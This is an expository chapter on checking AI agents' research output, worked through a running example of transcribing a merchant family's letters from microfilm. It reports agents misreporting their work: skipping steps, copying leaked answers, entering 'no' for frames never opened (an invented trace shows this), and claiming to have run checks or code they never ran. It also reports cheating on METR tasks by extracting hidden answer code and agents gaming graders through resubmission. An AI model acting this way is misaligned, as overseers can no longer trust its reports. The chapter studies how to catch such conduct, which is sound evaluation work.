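All four tests compare claims with documents, but none tests whether the documents are a good guide to what happened. Finn and Khosrowi argue that chatbots built on archives make this second question easy to forget. In what they call "instant history", an archive may invite users to "ask the archives" a question about the past, and they get a confidently worded paragraph with references. The chatbot has skipped or rushed the work a historian would do to choose sources, ask who made them and why, and compare them with other research.

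Finn and Khosrowi give some evidence that people misunderstand what an archive chatbot gives them. When the European Parliament's archive launched its chatbot, one commenter welcomed a history that was "not filtered, not opinionated". But the chatbot based each answer on at most ten documents, drawn from 75,000 checked files out of 1.5 million. The comment is only an anecdote, and Finn and Khosrowi don't measure how common such beliefs are.

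They also answer the objection that none of this is new, since bad history has always existed and many people never thought of archives as selective. They reply that chatbots make an old problem worse because they are less transparent than human experts and more likely to make mistakes, and because their smooth answers hide how much interpretation went into them. This is plausible for members of the public, but less convincing for a historian who wrote the definition of a relevant document and kept a list of every rejected page, and so knows much more about the selection than a chatbot's user does.

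The software could also link every statement to its source. The chatbots that Finn and Khosrowi discuss already give references, and HistAgent returns quotations with page details and links. In the microfilm job, each reel and frame number could link to the page image. Readers could then see some of what transcription loses, such as a deletion or a second person's handwriting, though not a change of ink, because the film is black and white.

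A linked image of a source shows only what is on the page. Suppose the report states that the *Marigold* landed 12 casks of wine in 1795, with a link to the customs entry. The entry shows only that the captain declared 12 casks. If he smuggled in another 20, every claim in the report could match its document and the account of the trade would still be wrong. The image also doesn't show which other books the customs house threw away. Ordinary footnotes have the same limits, which is why historians discuss their sources as well as citing them.

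Finn and Khosrowi suggest that archives describe clearly which documents a chatbot draws on, and call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They are unsure how much warnings help, since users may not recognize an error when they see one. For the Pascoe report, the historian could write a short note on the sources:

> This report uses 570 documents from 40 reels of microfilm. The archive filmed its customs books and merchants' letters but not its court records. Customs entries show what captains declared, which may differ from what they carried. Few letters to the firm survive, so the customers' side of any dispute is mostly missing.

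## Checking how the result was produced

Suppose the historian checks 100 rows of the Pascoe table and every one is right. The agent may still have worked in a way that makes the other rows unreliable:

- It skipped steps. For example, it read only the first page of each long letter, and most of the letters in the sample were short.
- It copied from a leaked source. It found the historian's reference answers in the project folder, or a published edition of some of the letters. The copied rows are right, but they show nothing about the letters that it had to read for itself.
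- It invented intermediate data. When a reel wouldn't open, it marked the frames "no" without seeing them.
- It claimed checks that it never ran. The report states that it compared every quotation with the page image, but it didn't open any images after writing the draft.

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that answered research questions. Some agents took an answer from a caption without analysing the image, or read only the abstract of a paper. Others relied on outdated facts from training, or wrote as if they had run code when they hadn't. Some of these answers were correct, so checking only the answers would miss the problem.

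### What a trace contains

The trace lists what happened during a run, in order. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, divide each record in it into four parts: the number of the step, the agent that acted, the content, and details such as the type of record. The content can be a message, the model's reasoning, or a tool call and its result. This is an invented extract from the microfilm job:

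| Record | Type | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,619 | Tool call | Open reel 22, frame 310 | Error: timed out |
| 42,620 | Tool call | Open reel 22, frame 310 | Error: timed out |
| 42,621 | Tool call | Enter "no" for frames 310 to 340 | 31 rows saved |
| 42,622 | Model's text | "Frames 310 to 340 contain nothing about the Pascoes." | |
| 42,623 | Tool call | Open reel 22, frame 341 | Image returned |

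The ledger now has a row for each of these frames, so it would pass a comparison with the inventory. A reviewer would have to read the trace to learn that the agent never saw 31 of them.

The harness normally records the tool calls, so they are better evidence than the model's own account of its work. But a script called "check quotations" could print "all quotations match" without opening any files, so the historian also has to read the script. And a record that the agent opened an image doesn't show that the model read it correctly. The historian needs a reference set to measure that.

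### Comparing the required steps with the steps taken

With two records per frame, the trace of the microfilm job would have 80,000 records, which would take 111 hours to read at five seconds each. A short program can do most of the checking by comparing the tool calls with the specification.

| Instruction | What the trace should contain |
|---|---|
| Open every frame | A successful opening of 40,000 different frames |
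| Reread the specification before each reel | 40 readings of the file, each before the first frame of a reel |
| Count the rows with a program | A run of the program, with the same totals as the report |
| Send nothing to other services | No calls to outside addresses |

The historian can then search for errors and repeated calls, and read the few records after each one. An error is harmless if the agent tried again and succeeded, but it matters if the agent gave up or wrote something down anyway, as in the extract.

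Unusual speed is another sign of trouble. A reel normally takes about 3.6 hours, so one that took 40 minutes needs an explanation. Reading perhaps 20 short, randomly chosen stretches of the trace is also worthwhile, because a program finds only the faults that someone thought to look for.

### A compliance score

Gritta and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each task, a person writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the process, such as whether the agent used a search tool to find a particular fact. A model reads the whole trace and answers them. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so an agent that fails an early question can still earn credit for later ones. In Huang and colleagues' measure of compliance, by contrast, one broken rule failed the run.

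A second version of the score gives more weight to the steps whose omission carries more risk. If question *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this can be written as

compliance = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

One task asked how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race. The agent first had to identify the race from something a driver had said in the previous one. The checklist had 12 questions, and the three agents did very differently on it:

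- GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but added up the points without running code, as the checklist required. Its unweighted score was 11/12, or 92%, and its weighted score was 84%.
- GPT-4.1-mini scored 97% on the weighted version but picked the wrong drivers, so its answer was wrong.
- o3-mini scored 25%. It never looked up the race calendar, chose a race from the wrong year, and wrote as if it had run code to add up the points. Its answer was also wrong.

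Gritta and colleagues tested the agents on 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark, and on five new ones. They wrote the new tasks because some GAIA answers have leaked onto the internet, where an agent can find them without doing the research.

| Agent | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 8 of 15 | 79.8% | 4 of 5 |
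| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 5 of 15 | 79.6% | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | 44.3% | 6 of 15 | 39.7% | 2 of 5 |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini got one more answer right than GPT-4.1-mini, although it followed the required process much less often. Someone who looked only at the answers would have no reason to prefer either. The study used few tasks and older models, so it shows that a model can do as well as another on answers and much worse on process, but not how often this happens with current agents. GPT-4.1's checklist answers matched people's on 95.6% of the GAIA questions and 98.1% of the new ones, compared with 91.3% and 74.1% for o3-mini.

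### When several routes are valid

One objection to detailed checklists is that a job can be done well in many ways, so a checklist could reward an agent for following the listed steps rather than for doing good work. GPT-4.1 lost points in the Formula 1 task for a sum it got right. If the historian's checklist required the agent to read the reels in order, an agent would lose points for noticing that two reels had the wrong labels and swapping them.

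The best reply is to score only the steps that are required or forbidden. Gritta and colleagues partly take this approach, suggesting that a checklist might allow an agent to go straight to the right web address without searching, but not to recall from memory a critical fact that it should have looked up.

To decide whether a step belongs on the list, the historian can ask whether they would reject a correct result because the agent had skipped it. They would reject a "no" for a frame the agent never opened, since it could be right only by luck, but they would accept a correct transcription made without enlarging the image. It also helps to state the condition to be met rather than the tool to use, since "Every transcription comes from the page image" leaves the agent more freedom than "Use the image viewer on every page."

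This answers most of the objection, but a short list can't forbid a shortcut that nobody foresaw. Gritta and colleagues therefore recommend looking closely at any run where compliance and accuracy diverge. A correct answer with a low compliance score may come from a leaked source, a bad checklist or a better method than the one the historian had in mind.

### How the rule on shortcuts changes a result

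When a model takes a forbidden shortcut, whoever checks the work must also decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR measured the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

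| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's work is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

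The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with the Pascoe letters. Suppose the agent read 70 of 100 sampled letters from the film and got 60 right, then copied the other 30 correctly from a published edition, although the specification forbade copying from it. Its accuracy is 60% if the copies count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 60/70, or 86%, if the historian leaves them out.

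Leaving out the published letters overstates the agent's accuracy if they were also the hardest to read. METR had a similar problem, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. If the historian wants to know how well the agent reads unpublished letters, the best solution is to have it read the 30 letters again without access to the edition. The rule for counting shortcuts belongs in the acceptance criteria. METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to state plainly which sources are off limits.

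### Finding the first wrong step

When a check finds a fault, the historian needs to know where it began, because later steps may all depend on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests. Agents that could complete most requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Agents that reviewed the work could barely tell whether it was correct.

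*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 traces of failed runs and had people mark the first wrong step in each. It defines this as the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and was never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the price of a room for one night as the price for two. A later check corrected a different sum in the budget but not the room price. The later steps that used this price don't count as the first wrong step, because they only passed the error on. If an agent carries out a faulty instruction exactly, the instruction is the first wrong step. On the microfilm job, the first wrong step could be a line in the historian's own specification.

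These traces averaged 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 more steps followed the first wrong one. Automatic methods rarely found it:

| Traces | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Errors added by researchers, about 6 records per trace | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| Natural failures, about 27 steps per trace | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, natural failures, 156 steps per trace | Zhang and colleagues' own method | 24.1% |
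| LongRCA Bench | Best of five earlier methods | 13.2% |
| LongRCA Bench | One model reading the whole trace at once | 7.6% |

The first row is a poor guide to real work because the traces were short and someone had planted the errors. RecordRoute had also trained on other labelled failures of the same kind, which a historian does not have.

Results also vary widely for the same method. *FALAT* (2026) reports that its method found the exact step in 46.0% of one set of traces and 29.1% of another. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a different model on LongRCA Bench, where it found the exact step in 2.8%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) points out that scoring every step separately doesn't identify the step responsible for the failure, since a trace can contain several errors and only some of them affect the outcome.

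The task is hard for people too. When two annotators marked the same trace, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had experts settle the disagreements and dropped the traces that remained unclear.

The method is still useful for reading a long trace. A model summarizes the trace in segments and lists suspicious steps. The method then checks the original text of those steps and the instructions that came before them to see whether the error was already in the instructions. The step it identified was within five steps of the marked one in 37.4% of cases. A historian could likewise use a model's summaries to decide where to look, but should judge the fault from the original records.

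Most faults in the microfilm job should be easier to trace than these. If the table has the wrong date for the letter on reel 9, frame 412, a search for that frame will probably return only a few records. Errors in the report are harder to trace. If it treats two cousins as one person, the mistake could have been made at any letter that mentions either of them.

### Running the work again

If the agent used code, the strongest check is to rerun it on the same data and compare the results with the reported ones. Unlike the checklist, this doesn't depend on anyone's account of what happened. For the Pascoes, it covers the totals, the charts and the ranking of trading partners, which all come from the table.

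The script should run in a new folder that contains only the source data. Otherwise it may read an answer that the agent saved earlier. The historian can also change the data in a way that has a known effect. If they delete ten letters to Lisbon, the count of Lisbon letters should fall by ten. If the count stays the same, the script isn't counting the letters.

Rerunning code can't show that the code does the right thing. A script that counts each enclosure as a separate letter will give the same inflated total every time. Rerunning is also less conclusive for transcriptions, because a model may read the same page slightly differently the second time. A word that differs between runs needs checking, as it does when two models disagree on it.

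Running the original code is also different from rebuilding the analysis from a written description. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents reproduced the general conclusions of published work without the code, but needed the code to get the exact estimates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. So an agent's failure to rebuild a result from the description is only weak evidence against it. The historian needs the code for a proper test, which is one reason to keep it after the run.

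### What running the code found at Agent alphaXiv

The largest recent comparison of reading and running is Agent alphaXiv, an experiment by alphaXiv, a platform for discussing papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. Over 12 weeks from August to November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and attached their code and data. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, and the agents did the rest, although Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, notes that nobody has fully verified how much people intervened.

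According to the organizers' report, summarized in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and similar papers by people on a ten-point scale in a blind comparison. The agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher for rigour and 2.1 points higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. Papers by people scored 0.4 points higher for novelty and 0.3 points higher for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the papers by people.

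Those two models read only the text, so a study could score well for rigour even if its code was wrong. The agents' own journal shows how easily that can happen. While its reviewing system was out of action, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions instead, and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
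- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. Their objections therefore barely distinguished the faulty drafts from the corrected ones.

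Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. According to Maier, 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%) overturned the study's main conclusion. This shows that the reviewers couldn't tell from reading which criticisms would overturn a conclusion. It doesn't mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong, because the figures count criticisms rather than studies, and reviewers had already picked out these points as suspect.

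The agents had mostly reported their numbers correctly. When other agents recalculated the main findings from the saved output files, every figure they tested matched. But a number can match its file even when the experiment that produced it is wrong. For the Pascoes, the total in the report may match the table even if the script that filled the table counted every letter twice.

Running the code does not catch errors of interpretation either. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A historian could make the same mistake if the agent failed to open part of a reel and the historian read the resulting gap in the Pascoe letters as a fall in trade.

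### An agent that inspects replication packages

Many researchers publish a replication package, which contains the code, data and instructions that others need to repeat a study. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026), in *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, built an agent that inspects these packages in software engineering. They condensed 380 requirements from 34 sources into 51 criteria. The agent can check 31 of them, at an average cost of $0.71 per report. It looks for faults such as missing files or missing instructions, but doesn't establish that the results are reproducible.

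The researchers compared the agent's judgements with their own on five packages. The two agreed on 75.4% of the criteria overall, including 84.6% of those for code and software environment but only 38.0% of those for experimental rigour. The agent found 85.8% of the faults the researchers had marked, but they had marked only 56.7% of the faults it reported. Some of the false alarms arose because it was told to fail a criterion whenever the evidence was unclear. Others came from unusual layouts. For example, it could fail a package that reproduced everything with one script, because it expected a separate command for each figure.

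The agent was also biased against qualitative research, where the evidence may be interviews or documents and the analysis depends on the researcher's judgement. In one case, it recommended turning the materials of a qualitative study into a code repository. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir attribute this to the guidelines they based their criteria on, since those guidelines mostly concern research with code. They chose packages they already knew and didn't measure how far two people would agree, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

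Much of the Pascoe project would look like qualitative research to such an agent. It could usefully report that the table refers to a missing image, or that a script has no instructions. Its opinion on whether the historian was right to treat two cousins as one trading partner would be much less useful.

Before relying on an agent as an auditor, the historian can test it with known errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers corrupt some of a study's claims, then check whether an auditing agent can identify the corrupted ones from the record of the research. For the Pascoes, the historian could change five reel numbers and five sums in a copy of the report. An auditor that finds all five wrong reel numbers but only one wrong sum may be good enough to check references, but someone else will have to check the sums.

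## Using AI models as graders

A script can't tell whether a letter supports the claim that cites it, and checking all 200 claims in the Pascoe report by hand takes about ten hours. A model grader, a language model that scores another model's output, can do much of this work for about a dollar. But graders make mistakes, so the historian has to find out how often a grader is wrong, and whether it tends to be too lenient or too strict, before relying on its scores.

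### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a rubric | The request, the report and the criteria | One reading of the report, or one per criterion |
| Comparison of two reports | Both reports, usually with the request | Two readings per pair, one in each order |
| Model that opens the sources | The report and the documents it cites | One check per claim, plus reading the documents |
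| Panel of models | The same as its members | The cost of one grader times the number of members |

Han and colleagues use one model to score each report against their rubric and another to check its sources, which together costs $0.50 to $1.00 per report. The rubric grader gives every item a mark from 1 to 10 with a short reason, but it isn't given the sources. In the Pascoe report, it would probably accept the sentence that says the firm paid £48, because nothing in the report shows that the firm actually received the money.

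Comparing two reports is useful when a historian has to choose between two prompts or two agents. It doesn't show whether either report is good enough, since the better one may still contain an invented quotation. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of drafts. Six drafts make 15 pairs, or 30 comparisons if the grader reads each pair in both orders.

Han and colleagues' source checker first splits the report into claims and decides which of them a source could confirm. If a claim has no citation, the checker uses the citation from an earlier sentence that the claim depends on. It opens the cited pages and judges whether they support the claim. In tests against experts' answers, these judgements had an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 87% when the checker read only the relevant passages. Reading whole documents raised the score to 92%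 but cost more than three times as much. The step that splits up the report found only 91% of the claims that experts had marked, so in a report with 200 claims, about 19 would go unchecked. The checker also opens only cited documents, so it would not find the customs entry that the Pascoe report left out.

A grader that opens the page images also needs the archive's permission, and it may send them to a different company from the agent's.

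A panel makes scores more consistent. Han and colleagues measured reliability, which would be 1 if all graders gave each report the same score. It was 0.56 for a single grader and 0.87 for the average of five. The higher figure shows only that another panel of similar models would give similar scores, and all of them could be wrong in the same way. Five models also provide much less than five independent opinions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their points, against 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

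Averaging also causes trouble if some graders are stricter than others and not every grader scores every report. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) analyses a conference where three AI systems reviewed papers. The 315 papers received 830 reviews, so some had fewer than three. If one system was more lenient than the others, a paper's average score would depend partly on whether that system had reviewed it. Every member of a panel should grade every report, and the historian should compare the members' averages before setting a pass mark.

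### How well graders agree with experts

AI graders are better at ranking reports than at scoring them accurately. When an expert rated one of two reports higher, Han and colleagues' graders chose the same one 68% of the time if they gave only an overall impression, and 84% with the full rubric and a specialist's guidance. Two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. However, the experts still did better on the correlations given earlier.

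The specialist's guidance on what an adequate report on the topic had to contain also made the graders more consistent. Reliability for a single grader was 0.48 without a rubric, 0.38 with the 101 general items, and 0.56 with the specialist's guidance.

Sharma and colleagues tested graders on individual criteria, which is closer to what the historian needs. Even on yes-or-no criteria, the graders agreed with people about 12 to 17 points less than people agreed with each other at best. The three graders (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were within about four points of each other, so the choice of model mattered much less than ruling out half marks.

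These are 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at finding some kinds of error. Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a test of 15 models on three medical papers with planted mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the mistakes and even the weakest model found more than half, while 607 human reviewers had found 27% in 2008. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every fault and many may have stopped at the first serious one. The percentages also don't count false alarms, so a grader that objected to every sentence would score 100%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, although their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

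### Biases and how to test for them

Longer reports tend to get higher scores. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems, so length could account for 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Some of this is deserved, since a longer report can cover more criteria. They suggest separating the two effects by changing the length while keeping the information the same. The historian could pad a copy of the Pascoe report with 1,000 words of repetition and grade both versions. If the padded copy scores higher, the added length is raising the score.

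A grader that compares two reports may favour whichever it reads first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes. The share of changed verdicts also shows how serious the problem is. If the verdict changes for 10 of 30 pairs, a third of the verdicts depended on the order.

Graders may also favour text that resembles their own. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had one company's model judge reviews by another company's model. This helps, but they cite evidence that models can prefer AI-written text whichever model wrote it. They therefore also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the result.

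The same approach works for testing how a grader responds to a confident tone. Scalene (2026), a newsletter on peer review, describes an experiment in which researchers changed how strongly conference papers stated their claims and how prestigious the papers seemed, then measured the effect on two AI reviewers. The historian could replace "the war probably ended the trade" with "the war ended the trade" in a copy of the Pascoe report. The score should fall, because the letter doesn't support the stronger claim.

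*Just Ask the Model* lists further problems from recent studies. Small changes to the wording of the grader's task can shift its output systematically, and invisible text in a paper can raise its score. Graders also tend to use only part of the scale, and a good impression of one quality can raise their marks for others. Grading yes-or-no criteria one at a time should reduce both tendencies. The historian can deal with the other two problems by finalizing the grader's prompt before the run, and by searching a plain-text copy of the report for instructions before grading that copy.

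### AI and human reviews of the same articles

King and Worthington's study is a useful test of how much a model's verdict can prove. They run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays scholars to review colleagues' drafts before they go to a journal. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

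Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then ranked each pair of AI and human reviews overall, from the text of the reviews alone, and judged them on topics such as methods, theory and sources. Three former journal editors ranked ten randomly chosen pairs. According to Inside Higher Ed, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in 100% of pairs, and the editors preferred it in 87%.

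If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements. The 95% confidence interval would be 70% to 95% if those judgements were independent, but they aren't, because the three editors read the same pairs. Treating the sample as ten pairs, with the AI ahead in nine, widens the interval to 60% to 98%. That is still decent evidence that experienced editors would usually prefer the AI reviews of papers like these, but the interval is too wide to show how often. The sample is also too small to show in which fields or kinds of paper the human reviews were better.

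The study is weaker as evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time and agreed with the editors in 87% of judgements. A program that always answered "AI" would have agreed just as often, so Cohen's kappa is zero. GPT-5.5 may have been right each time an editor preferred the human review, but these overall rankings don't show that it can recognise a better human review.

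In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges didn't have the papers, so they could have been rewarding the form of a review over its substance. His critique draws partly on a review of the study that he had Claude write. The objection is fair for the overall ranking, but King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate and invented no sources. Musgrave also writes that the study had no test to separate form from substance, but this overlooks the rewritten reviews.

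Erz (2026) relays other criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A model generated the qualities on which the reviews were compared, and nobody checked them against a list that people had drawn up independently. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington say they included purely qualitative studies.

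Other comparisons give mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite one covering 40 manuscripts, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Their own study has not been peer reviewed, and they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls their study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help to improve papers, and argues that an accountable editor still has to decide what to publish. For the Pascoes, the study is a good reason to ask a model for criticisms of the draft, but it gives little reason to trust a model's verdict that the draft is sound.

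### Calibrating a grader on labelled claims

To learn how often a grader is wrong, the historian can run it on claims that people have already checked. Suppose it passes 98% of the sound claims and rejects 60% of the faulty ones, which means that it passes the other 40%. It then passes 88% of the claims in a new report. If *x* is the true share of sound claims, the passes come from two groups:

0.88 = 0.98*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*)

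Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (0.88 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) ≈ 0.83.

In general, if *a* is the share of claims the grader passes, *s* the share of sound claims it passes and *f* the share of faulty claims it passes,

corrected share = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the 200 claims in the Pascoe report, the estimated numbers are:

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 162 | 14 | 176 |
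| Grader rejects | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

The grader's score suggests 24 faulty claims, but there are probably about 35. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The grader's two rates are the same for the new report as for the labelled claims. They will probably differ between quotations and interpretations, so each type of claim needs its own rates.
- As in the correction for complaint letters, the labels are right, nobody used them to improve the prompt, and the model hasn't changed.
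- The grader passes sound claims more often than faulty ones. If the two rates are close, a small error in either one changes the answer a lot.

If the result is below 0% or above 100%, then either the rates don't fit the report or the samples are too small.

The earlier method for correcting the share of complaints requires people to code a random sample of the same letters. This method can reuse labelled claims from earlier reports, as long as they resemble the new ones, but finding enough faulty claims is difficult. If the 60% comes from 30 rejections among 50 faulty claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and the corrected share from 77% to 86%, even if the 98% is exact.

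The historian can create more faulty claims by altering sound ones, such as by swapping buyer and seller or changing "one innkeeper" to "all innkeepers". *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 in which the organizers tested their AI reviewer on published papers with added errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the tests on agents' traces. If the grader rejects 60% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, the corrected share is 74%, not 83%. At least some of the labelled faults should therefore come from real reports.

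### Criteria to keep from the agent

A grader's error rates can change once the agent starts working to satisfy it. Suppose the agent may rewrite a rejected claim and submit it again, as in systems where an agent revises its work until a grader passes it. Some rewrites will fix the fault, which is the purpose. But if a rewrite changes only the wording, and the grader has a separate 40% chance of passing it each time, the chance that it passes within three attempts is

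1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

The grader would then pass about 27 of the 35 faulty claims, up from 14. The correction above would no longer apply, because *f* would have risen from 0.40 to 0.78.

Training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. If a developer rewards a model for high scores from a grader, the model learns to produce whatever raises the score, including extra length if the grader favours it. Sharma and colleagues published their questions, criteria and grading code, so a later agent may have trained on them, which would make a high score weaker evidence of good research. People respond to known criteria too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when checks such as replication become universal requirements, authors focus on signalling rigour and neglect unrewarded work such as better theory.

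The historian should disclose every requirement, because the agent needs to know what a good report must do, but withhold some of the tests. For example, the specification should tell the agent to look for evidence against its conclusions, but it needn't mention that the grader will check for the customs entry of 1795. If the agent knew about that test, it could add one sentence about the entry instead of searching for other contrary evidence.

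As a similar precaution, King and Worthington wrote the special prompt for the AI reviewer before any judging, left the judging rubric out of it, and never adjusted it in response to the scores. They also suggest that authors could submit a paper with an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt, and that the editor could then run another review with private prompts.

If a report meets 95% of the criteria the agent was shown but only 60% of those withheld, the agent may be writing to satisfy the grader, although the withheld criteria could also be harder to meet. Feedback on a withheld criterion reveals it to the agent, so the historian should reserve a few for the final version.

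### What a grader may decide alone

UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that journals limit AI reviews to tasks they can validate, and leave final judgements to people. For a single project, a workable rule is that a grader may decide a check alone only if it has all the information it needs, the historian has measured its errors on labelled examples of the same kind, and those errors are small enough for the intended use.

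Letting a grader reject claims on its own and letting it pass them are separate decisions, because wrong rejections and wrong passes have different consequences. The grader in the example could reject claims on its own. Only about three of its 24 rejections would be wrong, and the agent would just have to look for better evidence for those three. The grader shouldn't pass claims for publication on its own, because it misses two in five of the faulty ones. Its passes might be good enough for a private index of topics in the report, where a wrong entry wastes a minute of a reader's time.

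## Where people must review, and how to make the review effective

Checking all 570 Pascoe documents against their page images, at four minutes each, would take 38 hours. A historian with 20 hours has to decide what to check, and an archive with millions of records has to be much more selective.

### A rule for placing review

Four questions help to decide whether a step needs a person:

1. How much harm would an error do?
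2. Could anyone undo it?
3. Would a cheaper check catch it?
4. Does someone have to answer for the decision?

A person should decide if someone has to answer for the result, or if an error could do serious harm that nobody can undo. In other cases, the historian can compare the time a review takes with the time it saves. If *p* is the chance that an error remains after the cheaper checks, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices it, and *c* the time it would cost later, then

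average time saved = *p* × *d* × *c*

Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of errors. If 3% of the place names in the Pascoe table are wrong and each takes ten minutes to correct later, reviewing a place name saves about 14 seconds on average, so it isn't worth opening the page image. If 2% of the quotations are wrong and a misquotation in print takes ten hours of letters and corrections to fix, reviewing a quotation saves almost ten minutes on average, so a five-minute review is worthwhile. These correction times are guesses, and damage to a reputation is hard to express in hours, but rough figures are enough to rule out many pointless reviews.

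Applied to archival and research work, the four questions give roughly this division:

| Step | Main consideration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Counting frames, checking formats | A script catches the errors | Script |
| Choosing the research question | Easy to change before the run, expensive afterwards | Historian, before the agent starts |
| Appraisal | Nobody can restore a destroyed record | Archivist |
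| Access and sensitivity | Nobody can take back a disclosure | Authorized member of staff |
| Describing people | A record may name the wrong person or repeat an insult | Archivist, from the agent's draft |
| Interpretation | No script can test it | Historian, after reading the main documents |
| Publication | The author answers for every claim | Author |

Describing people is a borderline case because an archivist can correct a description at any time, but others may have copied it by then. Schumann, Kühler and Mergel explain in *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (2026) that the Library of Congress sends its finished catalogue records to OCLC, a library cooperative from which other libraries download them.

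### Appraisal, access and sensitivity

Valdosta State University Archives' *AI-Assisted Archives Workflows*, a draft policy, divides tasks in a similar way. Staff may generally use AI to write small scripts, reformat lists or produce draft transcripts. They need more caution when it drafts descriptions, suggests subject terms, or extracts names and dates from poor OCR text. Without further review or policy, they may not:

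- let AI make appraisal, access, privacy or ethics decisions on its own
- upload restricted records to outside services without approval
- treat AI-written text as a final description
- run AI-written scripts that could destroy files without careful testing

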